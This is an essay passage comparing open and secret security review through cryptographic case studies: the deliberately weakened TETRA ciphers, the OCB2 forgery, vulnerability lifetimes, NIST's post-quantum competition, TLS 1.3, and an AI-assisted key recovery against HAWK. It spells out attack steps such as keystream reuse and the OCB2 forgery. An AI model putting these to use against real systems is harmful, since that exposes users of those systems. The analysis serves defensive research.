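Nobody disputes that the weakening was deliberate. Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, said in Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that a cipher with 80 effective bits could not have been exported. He thought 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. That is hard to accept, since 32 bits allows only 4.3 billion keys, which was not a large number for a computer even in the 1990s. The manufacturers knew about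 the reduction, but because the cipher was secret, customers could not learn how little protection they had bought unless a manufacturer told them. ETSI (2023) rejected the word "backdoor" on the grounds that export rules determine the strength of all such encryption.

#### A flaw in the public part

The second critical flaw affects all the ciphers, and researchers could have found it without seeing any of them. A TETRA radio encrypts a message by combining it with a keystream, a string of bits that the cipher generates from the key and the current time. If the radio uses the same keystream for two messages, someone who can guess one can read the other. Using the time is meant to prevent this, since it never repeats, but radios take the time from broadcasts that are neither encrypted nor authenticated. An attacker who imitates a base station can set a radio's clock back to the time of an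 earlier message, and the radio will generate the same keystream again.

The relevant rules are in ETSI's public documents, but Meijer and colleagues suspect that keeping the rest closed discouraged people from studying the system at all. The equipment was also hard to get, so anyone who suspected the flaw would have had trouble testing it. Publication alone didn't reveal the flaw, which complicates any simple argument about secrecy.

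According to the paper, at least two flaws besides the one in TEA1 involved the secret algorithms, although Murgatroyd told Zero Day that none did. One arises during authentication, when the radio and the network each contribute to a session key. The algorithms combine the two contributions so that they cancel if they are equal. Someone posing as the network can make them equal by predicting the radio's random number, which produces a key of all zeros. The Motorola radio generated its random numbers only from its clock, so they were predictable. The public specification doesn't mention that security depends on this number, so only someone who had read the secret algorithms could have noticed. The same was true of a weakness in how TETRA hides the identities of radios.

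Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had already found the TEA1 flaw after receiving TEA1 and TEA2 from an anonymous source, but they did not intend to publish it. ETSI reported no known attacks on working networks, though Murgatroyd agreed with the interviewer that an intelligence agency that was listening in would be unlikely to have told him.

#### After the disclosure

Midnight Blue informed the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre in December 2021 and published in August 2023, after an extended embargo that gave manufacturers time to prepare patches. ETSI had meanwhile revised the standard and added three ciphers, TEA5 to TEA7, which it also kept secret. Murgatroyd said it did so because governments had strongly recommended it. He admitted that the researchers had shown ETSI three vulnerabilities it hadn't known about, but he still called obscurity a way of maintaining security.

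Within months, ETSI (2023) reversed its position, announcing in November that its committee had agreed by consensus to publish all the ciphers, old and new. It now endorsed public review before widespread deployment, although TETRA had already been in wide use for decades. The cryptographer Matthew Green had already said in Zero Day's *Standards Body Considers Uncloaking Secret Encryption Algorithms* that he could see no reason to keep algorithms secret unless they were intentionally weak.

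Publication quickly drew in cryptographers. *Observations on TETRA Encryption Algorithm TEA-3* (2025) describes TEA1, TEA4 and TEA7 as obviously weakened, so the 2022 replacements also included a weak cipher. The paper's main subject is TEA3. Midnight Blue had noticed that one of TEA3's lookup tables gives the same output for two different inputs, which is very unusual, and a cryptographer told Zero Day in 2023 that he expected a published attack within a year. The 2025 paper found that the 80-bit register that processes the key splits into two 40-bit ones. That looks like another deliberate weakness, but it hasn't led to a practical attack. The UK government's cryptographers had told Murgatroyd that the table did no harm. They may well have been right, and outsiders can now check their claim.

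Customers who depended on TEA1 still needed protection. In July 2023 ETSI, also speaking for the industry group TCCA, recommended end-to-end encryption, a second layer that only the sender and the recipient can remove. Intelligence agencies and special forces already used it. Midnight Blue wanted to find out whether it was secure, but the products were proprietary and hard to obtain. According to the talk's description in the programme of the hacker camp WHY2025 (2025), the team was scammed while trying to buy a Motorola device. They eventually extracted an implementation from a Sepura radio.

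Midnight Blue presented the results in August 2025, and they resembled those of 2023. One of the available algorithms was AES with its 128-bit key cut to 56 bits. An attacker without a key could inject speech into an encrypted call, and listeners couldn't tell it from genuine speech. Midnight Blue tested only one product but believes that product follows the industry's recommendations closely, so others probably share at least some of the flaws.

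The team also returned to the TETRA standard. They found that ETSI's repair for the keystream flaw did not work, and that networks running TEA1 alongside a stronger cipher, such as TEA3, used the same network key for both. An eavesdropper could recover the key through TEA1 and then decrypt the TEA3 traffic. Some operators had set up such mixed networks to reduce the danger from TEA1.

The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025) reports ETSI's reply that the end-to-end encryption was not part of its standard, that a security group within TCCA had produced it, and that customers were free to buy an alternative. That is true, but two years earlier ETSI had recommended end-to-end encryption without telling anyone to check for a weakened version. There was no evidence of attacks at the time of the disclosure, but most of the flaws in the protocol and the encryption had no patch. Operators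 could only switch off TEA1, replace their keys, or add a separate layer of encryption.

The 2025 findings are stronger evidence against secrecy than the age of TEA1. By 2023 ETSI and the manufacturers knew that outsiders had found serious flaws, so they had good reason to examine the rest of the system. They still shipped an ineffective repair and directed users to a product with a weakened option. Private reviewers who had signed agreements either missed these problems or found them and did not warn users.

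### OCB2

Unlike TETRA's ciphers, OCB2 was open to public review from 2004, when Phillip Rogaway, a respected cryptographer, published it with a proof of security. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it in 2009. OCB2 is a mode of operation, a method for applying a cipher such as AES to messages longer than one block. It encrypts a message and computes a tag, a short value that lets the recipient detect tampering. In October 2018, Inoue and Minematsu showed how to forge a message with a valid tag after seeing the encryption of just one other message.

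The attack is short enough to follow in full. Let E be the block cipher with its secret key. For every message, OCB2 computes a secret mask L by encrypting a number that it uses only once. It then derives further masks 2L, 4L and so on. The symbol ⊕ means adding two blocks bit by bit without carrying, so that anything added to itself cancels, and the masks obey 6L ⊕ 2L = 4L. OCB2 encrypts a message of two full blocks, M₁ and M₂, as

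C₁ = 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ M₁)

C₂ = M₂ ⊕ E(4L ⊕ len)

where len is a public constant that encodes the length of the last block. For a message M of only one block, the formulas are

C = M ⊕ E(2L ⊕ len), with the tag E(6L ⊕ M)

The attacker asks for the encryption of a two-block message whose first block M₁ equals len. The first formula then reveals that E(2L ⊕ len) = C₁ ⊕ 2L. Next the attacker sends the recipient a one-block ciphertext, C₁ ⊕ len, with the same one-time number. The recipient decrypts it to

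M = C₁ ⊕ len ⊕ C₁ ⊕ 2L = 2L ⊕ len

and expects the tag E(6L ⊕ 2L ⊕ len), which is E(4L ⊕ len). By the second formula, that is just M₂ ⊕ C₂. The attacker knows both, so the forgery succeeds every time. No amount of key length helps, because the attack never touches the key.

The error in the proof involved the two ways OCB2 applies the cipher. For most blocks it adds a mask before and after encrypting, but for the last block it adds one only before. Using both ways is safe as long as they never share a mask. An honest sender never breaks this condition, but an attacker can trick a recipient into breaking it. In the attack, the sender uses 2L as the mask for a first block when encrypting, and the recipient uses it for a last block when decrypting. Rogaway's general theorem included the condition, but nobody had checked carefully enough that OCB2 always met it.

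Within weeks, two other cryptographers, Bertram Poettering and Tetsu Iwata, separately extended the forgery to attacks that recover message contents. Researchers also checked OCB2's relatives, OCB1 and OCB3, and found that the attack didn't apply to them. ISO decided to remove OCB2 from its standard.

The attack fits on half a page, yet it went unnoticed despite a public design, a security proof and review by an international committee. One possible reason is that the proof made looking for an attack seem like a waste of time. Openness helped a great deal once somebody looked. Inoue and Minematsu needed only the published paper, whereas Midnight Blue had to break into a radio before it could begin. Anyone could also check for themselves how far the damage extended.

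OCB2 is a reason for caution when an AI developer publishes a classifier's design and hears of no break after a year, because nobody may have tried to break it.

### Lifetimes of flaws in software

Too few standards have been broken to support statistics, but thousands of flaws have been found in software. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter made one of the first careful measurements of how long such flaws go unnoticed. They studied 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, and traced each to the version that introduced it. Of the 140, 62% predated the first version in the study. Reports of these older flaws became rarer over time, so the software was improving, but slowly. Finding half of them took at least 2.6 years.

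In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues automated the tracing of flaws to their origins in eleven open-source projects. The origin of a single flaw is hard to date, so they used a method that can be wrong about individual flaws but gives a good average over many. The average lifetime was about four years, ranging from about two years for the Chromium browser to seven for the encryption library OpenSSL. The flaws that developers fixed were also getting older from year to year, partly because the code itself was getting older.

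Both studies count a flaw's lifetime as ending when the public or the developers learn of it. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits for zero-day vulnerabilities. On average, the flaws became public 6.9 years after their private finders discovered them. A quarter became public within a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile.

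AI systems have recently found flaws far older than these averages. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Earlier that year, the company AISLE used its own AI system to find a batch of flaws in OpenSSL, some of which it dated to the late 1990s. The companies chose which finds to publicise, so these ages are extremes rather than averages. The maintainers fixed the flaws.

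The OpenBSD flaw dates from about 1999, so it was in the code for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. It isn't among their 140 flaws because nobody had found it yet.

### Why the figures mislead

Every study of lifetimes leaves out the flaws that nobody has found, and a small calculation shows how much this can matter.

Suppose a program starts with 100 flaws, and each remaining flaw has a 5% chance of discovery every year. The true average lifetime is 1/0.05 = 20 years. After ten years, people have found 100 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰), or about 40 flaws. None of these lasted more than ten years, and their average lifetime is only 5.1 years. Now suppose the discovery rate stays the same for another ten years, and in year 21 a much better tool finds all the remaining flaws.

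| When someone does the count | Flaws found so far | Average lifetime of those flaws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After 10 years | 40 | 5.1 years |
| After 20 years | 64 | 8.8 years |
| After the thorough search in year 21 | 100 | 13.2 years |

The first count is too low by a factor of four. The second suggests that reviewers have become slower, although their chance of finding each flaw hasn't changed. The third looks the worst, even though it comes right after the most successful search in the program's history. When an AI system finds a 27-year-old bug, the bug's age shows how weak the earlier searches were, but the discovery is good news for users. Similarly, the short lifetime of the Fable 5 bypass is weak evidence of the review's quality, because the safeguard was too new for a bypass to have gone unnoticed for long.

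The table of standards is also biased because it includes only standards that failed, not similar ones that didn't. AES is missing, for example, because nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher since its adoption in 2001. The table also omits designs that were broken before they were standardised, such as SIKE and HAWK, although early review did the most good in those cases. A fair comparison of open and secret designs would require a list of all of them, with a record of how hard people had tried to break each one. No such list exists for secret designs, and one could hardly be compiled.

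Finally, the date of public discovery does not show who knew about a flaw earlier. A flaw with a lifetime of ten years does no harm in that time if nobody notices it, but if a criminal group finds it after three years, users are in danger for the other seven. RAND's figures suggest that such private knowledge can easily last that long. With TEA1 it lasted all 28 years, because the cipher's designers knew about the weakness from the start.

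## What open standards processes caught and missed

Most of the flaws in trusted standards were discovered only after people already depended on them. Open competitions are meant to get attackers to look for flaws earlier. NIST has run several, and the largest drew 69 designs, enough to estimate how many flawed designs the process catches and how quickly.

### How a NIST competition works

A competition starts with a call for proposals that defines what counts as secure. In December 2016 NIST opened its post-quantum competition to find public-key encryption and signatures that would withstand quantum computers. Breaking any entry had to take at least as much computation as finding a 128-bit AES key, which NIST estimated at about 2¹⁴³ elementary operations on an ordinary computer. Entrants also had to state which security property they claimed. For a digital signature, the property is that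 someone who can obtain signatures on any messages they choose still can't forge one on a new message. When the required computation and the property are both written down, outsiders can usually agree on whether an attack has succeeded.

Entrants then submit a package. *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2024) lists what a later competition required: a written specification, reference and optimised programs in C, sample inputs with the correct outputs, patent statements, and a summary of known attacks with estimates of the computing resources each would need. NIST first checks only that the package is complete. In 2023 it accepted 40 of 50 packages without considering whether they were secure.

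Once NIST posts the accepted packages online, researchers begin attacking them. Anyone can file a comment, and NIST promises in *Round 3 Additional Signatures* to publish all relevant comments in full. Many of the breaks in the post-quantum competition first appeared as short messages on its public mailing list. The attackers are mostly academics, and many have entries of their own, which gives them more reason than most people to spend months on a rival's design. Ward Beullens, for example, helped to break four of the 69 post-quantum entries and is a designer of three of the nine schemes that reached the latest signature round.

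Designers may withdraw their entries or revise them between rounds. During the first post-quantum round, two researchers found that they could recover a key of the signature scheme Picnic in about 2⁶⁴ operations, given enough signatures. Picnic's team changed the design, and NIST advanced the new version. The Round2 and HILA5 teams merged their entries and left out the part of HILA5 that attackers had exploited. NIST becomes less tolerant of repairs late in the process, and it has warned that a large change may mean the design is too immature to standardise.

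At the end of each round, NIST picks the entries that will continue and publishes a report. After the last round, it drafts a standard, takes comments, and issues the final text. The first three post-quantum standards came out in August 2024, nearly eight years after the call.

The AES competition set the pattern by narrowing fifteen candidates to five finalists and then one winner. NIST followed it on a larger scale for SHA-3, a hash function, which condenses a file into a short fingerprint. It announced the competition in 2007, after cryptographers had broken MD5 and found serious weaknesses in its successor, SHA-1. NIST received 64 entries, accepted 51, and cut them to fourteen and then five. It chose Keccak in 2012 and published the standard in 2015. No practical attack has succeeded against the full design of either winner.

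### How many entries failed

Two winners are too small a sample for judging a selection process. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) instead checked how all 69 original submissions to the post-quantum competition had fared by November 1, 2023. Daniel Bernstein is a cryptographer who designs and attacks such schemes. He had a stake in the outcome because he co-designed several entries, only some of which NIST chose.

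He calls a submission broken if someone has publicly shown that defeating its claimed security property is easier than finding an AES-128 key. He applies the test to the smallest parameters (key lengths and similar settings) that the designers seriously proposed. Where the evidence is unclear, he counts the submission as unbroken. He ignores later repairs and programming errors, so he measures how often the original designs failed.

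This is the strict sense of "break", and some of the breaks have no practical use. EMBLEM is on the list because, even by a generous estimate, attacking it would take 2¹³⁶ operations instead of 2¹⁴³. But Bernstein classes the attacks on 20 of the 33 broken submissions as demonstrated, and many of those were devastating. One recovered the secret of the Edon-K scheme in less than a minute, and another, on CFPKM, ran faster than the legitimate program.

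| Group of submissions | Number | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All first-round submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of round one | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Those of the 48 that NIST advanced | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Those of the 48 that NIST dropped | 20 | 2 | 10% |

Attackers broke 21 of the 69 submissions to NIST's post-quantum cryptography process during the first round, which lasted about thirteen months. This is close to the rate Bernstein had estimated from the fifteen AES candidates, that a new design had roughly a one in three chance of being publicly broken within a year.

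Attackers broke another twelve designs between January 2019 and late 2023, a quarter of those that had survived the first round. Averaged over each period, they broke about 28% of the remaining designs per year during the first round and about 6% per year afterwards. So a year of public attack removed many bad designs, but it didn't make the rest safe.

#### Why NIST's choices did worse

The last two rows of the table are the odd part. NIST had more information than anyone picking at random, and the designs it advanced failed more than three times as often as those it dropped. (It announced 26 candidates for the second round, but some were mergers and two were new designs, which is how Bernstein arrives at 28 of the originals.)

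Luck is one possible explanation for why ten of the twelve failures were among the 28 designs that advanced. If those 28 had been picked at random from the 48 designs, the chance of including at least ten of the failures would have been about 4%. Bernstein's figure is below 1%, but he calculates the chance of a rarer event, in which at least ten of the chosen designs fail and no more than twelve fail overall. Both calculations treat the failures as independent, and he points out that they weren't. Four of the ten used closely related mathematics and were broken by the same attack. Two others were related designs that had merged. Counting each of these families once leaves 6 failures among 24 advanced designs and 2 among 20 dropped ones, and a random selection would do at least that badly about 19% of the time. I would not conclude much from a gap of that size.

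Bernstein suggests two possible causes for the gap, if it is real, and both could apply. NIST may have cared more about speed than it admitted, and faster designs may tend to be weaker. Or the designs that NIST advanced may have attracted more attackers, in which case they look worse only because people examined them more closely. In his hypothetical example, researchers now break six of the twenty dropped designs and none of the others. The failure rate for all 48 survivors would then rise to 37.5%, and NIST's selection, at 35.7%, would look slightly better than average.

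The evidence is mixed on whether cryptanalysts pay more attention to designs that advance than to designs that are dropped. One team that attacked a family of signature schemes worked out numerical examples only for GeMSS, the member that NIST had kept, but the same attack also applied to the two that NIST had dropped. Several other dropped designs closely resemble ones that advanced, so attacks on those would probably work on them too. Settling the question would require a record of how cryptanalysts spent their time, and nobody seems to have kept one.

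### SIKE and Rainbow

Two of the ten failures came very late, after the designs had passed several rounds of review. Both designs turned out to be easy to break on ordinary hardware.

SIKE lets two people agree on a secret key over a public channel. David Jao and Luca De Feo published the underlying idea in 2011, and SIKE entered the competition in 2017. On July 5, 2022, NIST moved it into a fourth round for further study. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted an attack that recovered a key for the smallest current parameters in about ten minutes on a single processor core. Others soon improved the attack, and by 2023 an improved version broke the strongest parameters in 11 seconds.

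In SIKE, a user's secret is a path between two elliptic curves. With the smallest parameters, one user's path has 137 steps with three options at each, which gives about 3¹³⁷ possible paths, far too many to try. But each user also has to publish where the secret path sends certain points, so that the other can complete the exchange. Castryck and Decru used those points and a theorem that Ernst Kani proved in 1997 to test whether a guess at part of the path was right. An attacker can then work out the path a little at a time. At three guesses per step, that would take around 3 × 137 = 411 tests. The theorem was 25 years old by then, and cryptographers already knew that the extra points weakened some variants of the scheme, but no one had combined the two.

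SIKE was still at least one round away from becoming a standard. Google and Cloudflare had tested it in real browser connections in 2019, but they had combined it with a conventional key exchange, so breaking SIKE alone would not have exposed the traffic. SIKE's designers accepted the result, and NIST stopped considering it. Alagic and colleagues report that attempts to patch it were ineffective.

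In July 2020 NIST named Rainbow, a signature scheme that Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt had proposed in 2005, as one of three signature finalists. In February 2022 Beullens showed how to compute a Rainbow secret key in an average of 53 hours on a laptop, for the smallest parameter set from the second round. Less than five months later, NIST selected the other two finalists, Dilithium and Falcon, but not Rainbow.

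Rainbow is a variant of an older scheme, Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar (UOV), in which a signature is a solution to a set of quadratic equations that only the signer knows how to solve. Rainbow arranges the hidden structure in two layers to be more efficient. Beullens's attack exploited the layers and did not break UOV, which has only one. Beullens had published a weaker attack on Rainbow in October 2020, so both attacks came after NIST had made Rainbow a finalist. The timing fits the idea that selecting a scheme attracts attackers, though two papers by one person don't prove it.

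Rainbow had been public for seventeen years before it was broken, and SIKE's core idea for eleven. Several failed standards in the table lasted no longer. But when Rainbow and SIKE were broken, nobody had to recall radios or other equipment. NIST dropped both candidates, and the main consequence was that it had fewer alternatives left.

### From forty signature schemes to nine

After losing Rainbow, NIST had three signature schemes left. Two of them, Dilithium and Falcon, depend on the difficulty of similar problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, so a single mathematical advance might break both. The third, SPHINCS+, does not use lattices, but its signatures are large and slow to produce. NIST therefore called for additional signature schemes in September 2022. A new lattice scheme had to perform much better than both Dilithium and Falcon, and any other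 scheme had to perform much better than SPHINCS+.

Public comment on the 40 accepted entries began in July 2023. In October 2024 NIST kept 15, two of which merged, leaving 14 candidates. Alagic and colleagues explain why NIST kept each candidate and mention its concerns, but they give no detailed reasons for dropping the other 25 entries.

NIST gave more reasons for the next cut, in May 2026, when it reduced the fourteen schemes to nine. Ivezic's *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026) and Project Eleven's *Nine schemes advance to Round 3 of NIST's Additional Digital Signatures process* (2026) summarise these reasons similarly.

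| Eliminated scheme | Main reasons |
| --- | --- |
| CROSS | Signatures about as large as those of SPHINCS+, with a much less studied basis for security; an attack had forced its designers to change parameters |
| LESS | Very large public keys and slow operation; an attack had cut its security by 12 to 24 bits |
| Mirath | Much faster than before, but still not distinctive enough among similar schemes |
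| PERK | Slower than FAEST, and few people had studied the problem behind it |
| RYDE | Nearly the same sizes as MQOM, which was faster |

An attack that removes 24 bits of security makes a scheme about 17 million times easier to break, but it usually isn't fatal because designers can often choose larger parameters. Those make keys bigger or signing slower, and LESS was already large and slow.

NIST dropped Mirath, PERK and RYDE and kept three competing signature schemes, FAEST, SDitH and MQOM. In all six, the signer proves knowledge of a secret key by simulating a computation among several parties and revealing part of it. NIST had the most confidence in FAEST, whose security rests mainly on AES. SDitH relies on a problem that mathematicians have studied since the 1970s, and MQOM had the best performance.

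NIST kept four schemes from the UOV family, although attacks had weakened three of them in the same round. An attack that Lars Ran published in 2025 pushed three of UOV's four parameter sets below their security targets and reduced the security of the smallest version of MAYO by about 30 bits. An adapted version broke most of SNOVA's parameter sets. Only QR-UOV was unaffected. In 2026, Hiroki Furue and Yasuhiko Ikematsu published a further attack. SNOVA's designers replied in a public comment, *Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT*, that the new attack also affected UOV and that they wanted to see more cryptanalysis before proposing new parameters.

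Ivezic gives NIST's reasons for this leniency. No attack had defeated the basic UOV construction, and each scheme still had parameters that nobody had broken. Ran's original attack works only in arithmetic where any number added to itself gives zero, so the designers can switch to a different kind of arithmetic. Success would be valuable because UOV's smallest signatures are 96 bytes, compared with 2,420 for Dilithium's. NIST also said it was unlikely to standardise any of the four without another round.

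The last two candidates were SQIsign and HAWK. SQIsign has 148-byte signatures and uses the same area of mathematics as SIKE, but it doesn't publish the extra points that made SIKE breakable. HAWK was the only lattice scheme left, and NIST now lists it as withdrawn by its own team. NIST expects the third round to take about two years, according to *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026).

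A successful attack did not always eliminate a design, and some designs were eliminated without one. Someone had to judge whether the weakness was fundamental to the design, whether its designers could repair it, and whether the repaired design would be worth having. A developer that opened a safety mechanism to review would have to make the same judgements, probably with less time.

### TLS 1.3 and its predecessors

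Instead of holding competitions, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes most internet standards by editing a single design in public until its members broadly agree. Its best-known security standard is Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects web pages with an https address. TLS allows a rough before-and-after comparison because the IETF changed the stage at which it invited people to look for attacks.

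Up to TLS 1.2, published in 2008, the IETF released each version of the protocol and repaired it when researchers found flaws. Some of the repairs failed. In 2009 researchers noticed that an attacker between a browser and a website could send the site a request and then splice the browser's connection onto it, so that the site treated both parts as coming from the same user. The IETF published a fix in early 2010 that tied the two parts together. In 2014 another team showed that an attacker could get around the fix by setting up two connections with matching identifying values, and the IETF published a second repair in 2015. Each time, the operators of millions of servers had to install new software.

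The IETF asked academics to attack the drafts of TLS 1.3. The protocol went through 28 drafts between 2014 and 2018, and in 2016 researchers held a workshop on whether it was ready. Kenneth Paterson and Thyla van der Merwe described this process as a shift from patching the protocol after it was released and broken to breaking and fixing it before release.

Van der Merwe also worked with Cas Cremers, Marko Horvat and Sam Scott to build a formal model of the tenth draft and search it for attacks with a program called Tamarin. They found one in a proposed addition that let a server ask a user to prove their identity in the middle of a connection. Suppose Alice connects to a dishonest server, which opens its own connection to Bob's server. By resuming both connections with matching values, the dishonest server can make Alice's look identical to Bob's. When Bob asks for proof of identity, the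 dishonest server passes the request to Alice and her signature back to Bob, who then believes he is talking to her. Lowe's attack on the Needham–Schroeder protocol had used the same kind of relay. The working group changed what the signature covers, and no user had to install a patch.

The analysts also missed an attack that Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described in March 2019, seven months after the final version of TLS 1.3 came out. The attack, which they called Selfie, affects devices that share a secret key in advance and can act as either client or server. When Alice's device tries to reach Bob's, an attacker sends its messages back to it. Because Alice's device has the key, it answers itself correctly and concludes that it has reached Bob. If the message was an instruction to delete a file, Alice's device deletes her own copy. The proofs had assumed that each key belonged to one client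 and one server with fixed roles, and, as with WPA2, they were correct about the case they covered. Ordinary web browsing doesn't use such keys, so the damage was limited, and the IETF later published advice on how to avoid the attack.

By this comparison, early review did well. It caught a serious flaw while it was still easy to fix, and the flaw it missed affected an unusual setup. But TLS 1.3's designers also had twenty years of attacks to learn from, and they removed many of the old features that had caused trouble. They might have produced a better protocol even without the reviewers, though they probably would not have avoided the flaw found with Tamarin.

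### Bernstein's criticisms of competitions

Bernstein mainly objects that people trust competitions without having measured them. The data contradict three optimistic hypotheses he set out: that at least 90% of new entries are secure, that at least 90% of those that survive a round are secure, and that at least 90% of those NIST selects are secure.

Schemes must survive more than one round before they are adopted, and none of the four that NIST chose in July 2022 was among the 33 failures Bernstein counted. He argues that this is weak evidence that the process works, because a process that skips every design with a known break will have a perfect record on the day it chooses. Finding out whether the chosen designs are secure takes years. SIKE, which was later broken, had no known break when NIST advanced it. A handful of chosen schemes is also too small a sample to distinguish a failure rate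 of 1% from one of 20%.

His second criticism is that every entry adds to the work of a small number of cryptanalysts, and inviting public comment doesn't guarantee that anyone will comment. As far as he could find, the only public comment specifically on EMBLEM was about a discrepancy in its code. NIST answers that competitions focus the attention of cryptographers around the world, and that narrowing the field focuses it further. The late attacks on Rainbow are consistent with this, but they also suggest that the earlier rounds were less thorough than they appeared.

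The rules can also affect which attacks researchers work on. None of the breaks in the post-quantum competition used a quantum computer, even in theory. Bernstein thinks NIST's security target may be part of the reason. An entry failed if an attack needed fewer than about 2¹²⁸ ordinary operations or about 2⁶⁴ quantum ones, and for most entries the known attacks were much closer to the first limit. Researchers therefore had more to gain by improving ordinary attacks, and they took years to estimate how much computation one promising quantum method would need. He admits other explanations are possible, such as that quantum attacks are hard to find or that few of the entries are vulnerable to them.

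A competition also can't correct a badly chosen requirement. The US government chose the Data Encryption Standard (DES), its first public cipher, after an open call in the 1970s, and critics warned at once that its 56-bit key was too short. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key in under three days. The AES review missed a weakness in how the cipher was implemented. NIST's evaluators thought the table lookups in fast AES software were safe from timing attacks, but in 2005 Bernstein and others used such attacks to recover keys.

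Bernstein also disputes NIST's claim that "We operate transparently. We've shown all our work." In its report on the first post-quantum round, NIST didn't say how much weight it gave to speed or elegance, or why it had dropped seventeen of the unbroken designs. Bernstein obtained some internal documents only through freedom of information proceedings. NIST's published reasons for eliminating five signature schemes in 2026 partly answer this objection, although it had offered nothing comparable for the 25 it dropped in 2024. A sceptic will see its decision to keep the damaged UOV schemes for their small signatures as more evidence that it puts performance first. In its defence, NIST announced the risk openly and postponed any standard.

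None of this shows that another method would do better. Bernstein says he compared selections within one competition and didn't compare competitions with anything else. Closed committees produced GEA-1 and the TETRA ciphers, and at least three of those ciphers had deliberate weaknesses. But nobody can calculate a failure rate for closed processes, because the committees never published the designs they rejected.

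## The HAWK withdrawal and the use of AI systems as reviewers

HAWK was the only lattice scheme among the nine signature candidates that NIST kept in May 2026. It was withdrawn eleven weeks later, after researchers at Anthropic used an AI system to find an attack that almost three years of public review had missed. The case is evidence about both open competitions and the use of AI systems as reviewers.

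### From submission to withdrawal

Ten cryptographers submitted HAWK in June 2023. Its signatures were 555 bytes, less than a quarter of the size of Dilithium's, and it needed only whole-number arithmetic, which suits cheap devices. NIST advanced it in October 2024 and again on May 14, 2026, when NIST also asked for more analysis of the mathematical problem that protects HAWK's secret keys.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the attack came about. The researcher who ran the project knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Several copies of Claude Mythos Preview read the literature, ran experiments and exchanged messages, while the researcher mostly gave advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. One copy rejected the decisive idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work. Finding, developing and checking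 the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for model access.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, giving them weeks to study it privately before it published the attack, with working code, on July 28. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security vendor that followed the discussion on NIST's public mailing list, reports that a cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours and that the designers withdrew HAWK after about 17 hours. The Hacker News (2026) found no independent reproduction of the key recovery when it looked on July 29, but the designers, who had more reason than anyone to dispute the attack, accepted it.

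### What a symmetry gives away

HAWK uses the simplest kind of lattice, a grid of squares extended to many dimensions (1,024 in the HAWK-512 version). The public key describes this grid using long, slanting steps, and the secret key lets its holder convert these into short steps at right angles.

In a two-dimensional version, the public key gives the squared lengths of two arrows, u and v, as 5 and 2, and their dot product, which depends on the angle between them, as 3. The secret is that u − v is the side of a square, since its squared length is 5 − 2 × 3 + 2 = 1. Anyone can find this by trial and error with two arrows, but with 1,024 there are far too many combinations to try.

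A symmetry is a movement that carries the grid onto itself, such as reflecting squared paper in one of its lines. In the example, one reflection sends u to 3u − 4v and v to 2u − 3v. An attacker who knows this reflection can look for the points it doesn't move. It sends the point xu + yv to (3x + 2y)u − (4x + 3y)v, so the point stays in place only if y = −x. The points that stay in place are therefore the multiples of the secret, u − v, and the attacker has to search only one dimension instead of two.

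Van Gent and HAWK co-designer Ludo Pulles proved in *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key* (2025) that a similar shortcut would work on HAWK. Anyone who knew a suitable symmetry could halve the number of dimensions, which would also halve the scheme's bits of security. HAWK's obvious symmetries don't help, and nobody knew how to find a useful one from the public key.

Mythos Preview found a way to recover the key, and Straznickas and Weis describe the method in full in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. HAWK stores its numbers as the coefficients of polynomials. Earlier attacks on this kind of problem compared the key with its complex conjugate. The new attack compares it with the result of replacing x by −x, which flips the sign of every odd power. This comparison defines a symmetry that is one of the shortest vectors in a second grid, which anyone can compute from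 the public key. The attacker searches the second grid for the symmetry, then looks for the key among the points that the symmetry leaves in place.

The number of operations such a search needs grows roughly as 2^(0.292d), where d is the dimension of its hardest step. For HAWK-256, a deliberately weak version that the designers published as a target, the attack cuts d from 211 to 129. This reduces the operations for that step from about 2⁶² to 2³⁸, a factor of 2²⁴, or 17 million. Anthropic's announcement gives the old number as 2⁶⁴, which would make the factor 2²⁶, or 67 million. At a billion operations per second, 2⁶⁴ operations take 585 years and 2³⁸ take under five minutes. These estimates leave out many overheads, and the real recovery took a few hours on a 96-core server.

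| Version | Hardest search before | Hardest search now | Total cost before | Proven upper limit now | Heuristic estimate now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HAWK-512 | 452 dimensions | 257 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | about 2⁸¹ |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 dimensions | 513 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | about 2¹⁴⁷ |

Breaking HAWK-512 was supposed to take at least as many operations as breaking AES-128, about 2¹⁴³. It now takes far fewer, so this is a break in the strict sense, although Straznickas and Weis did not try to recover a HAWK-512 key.

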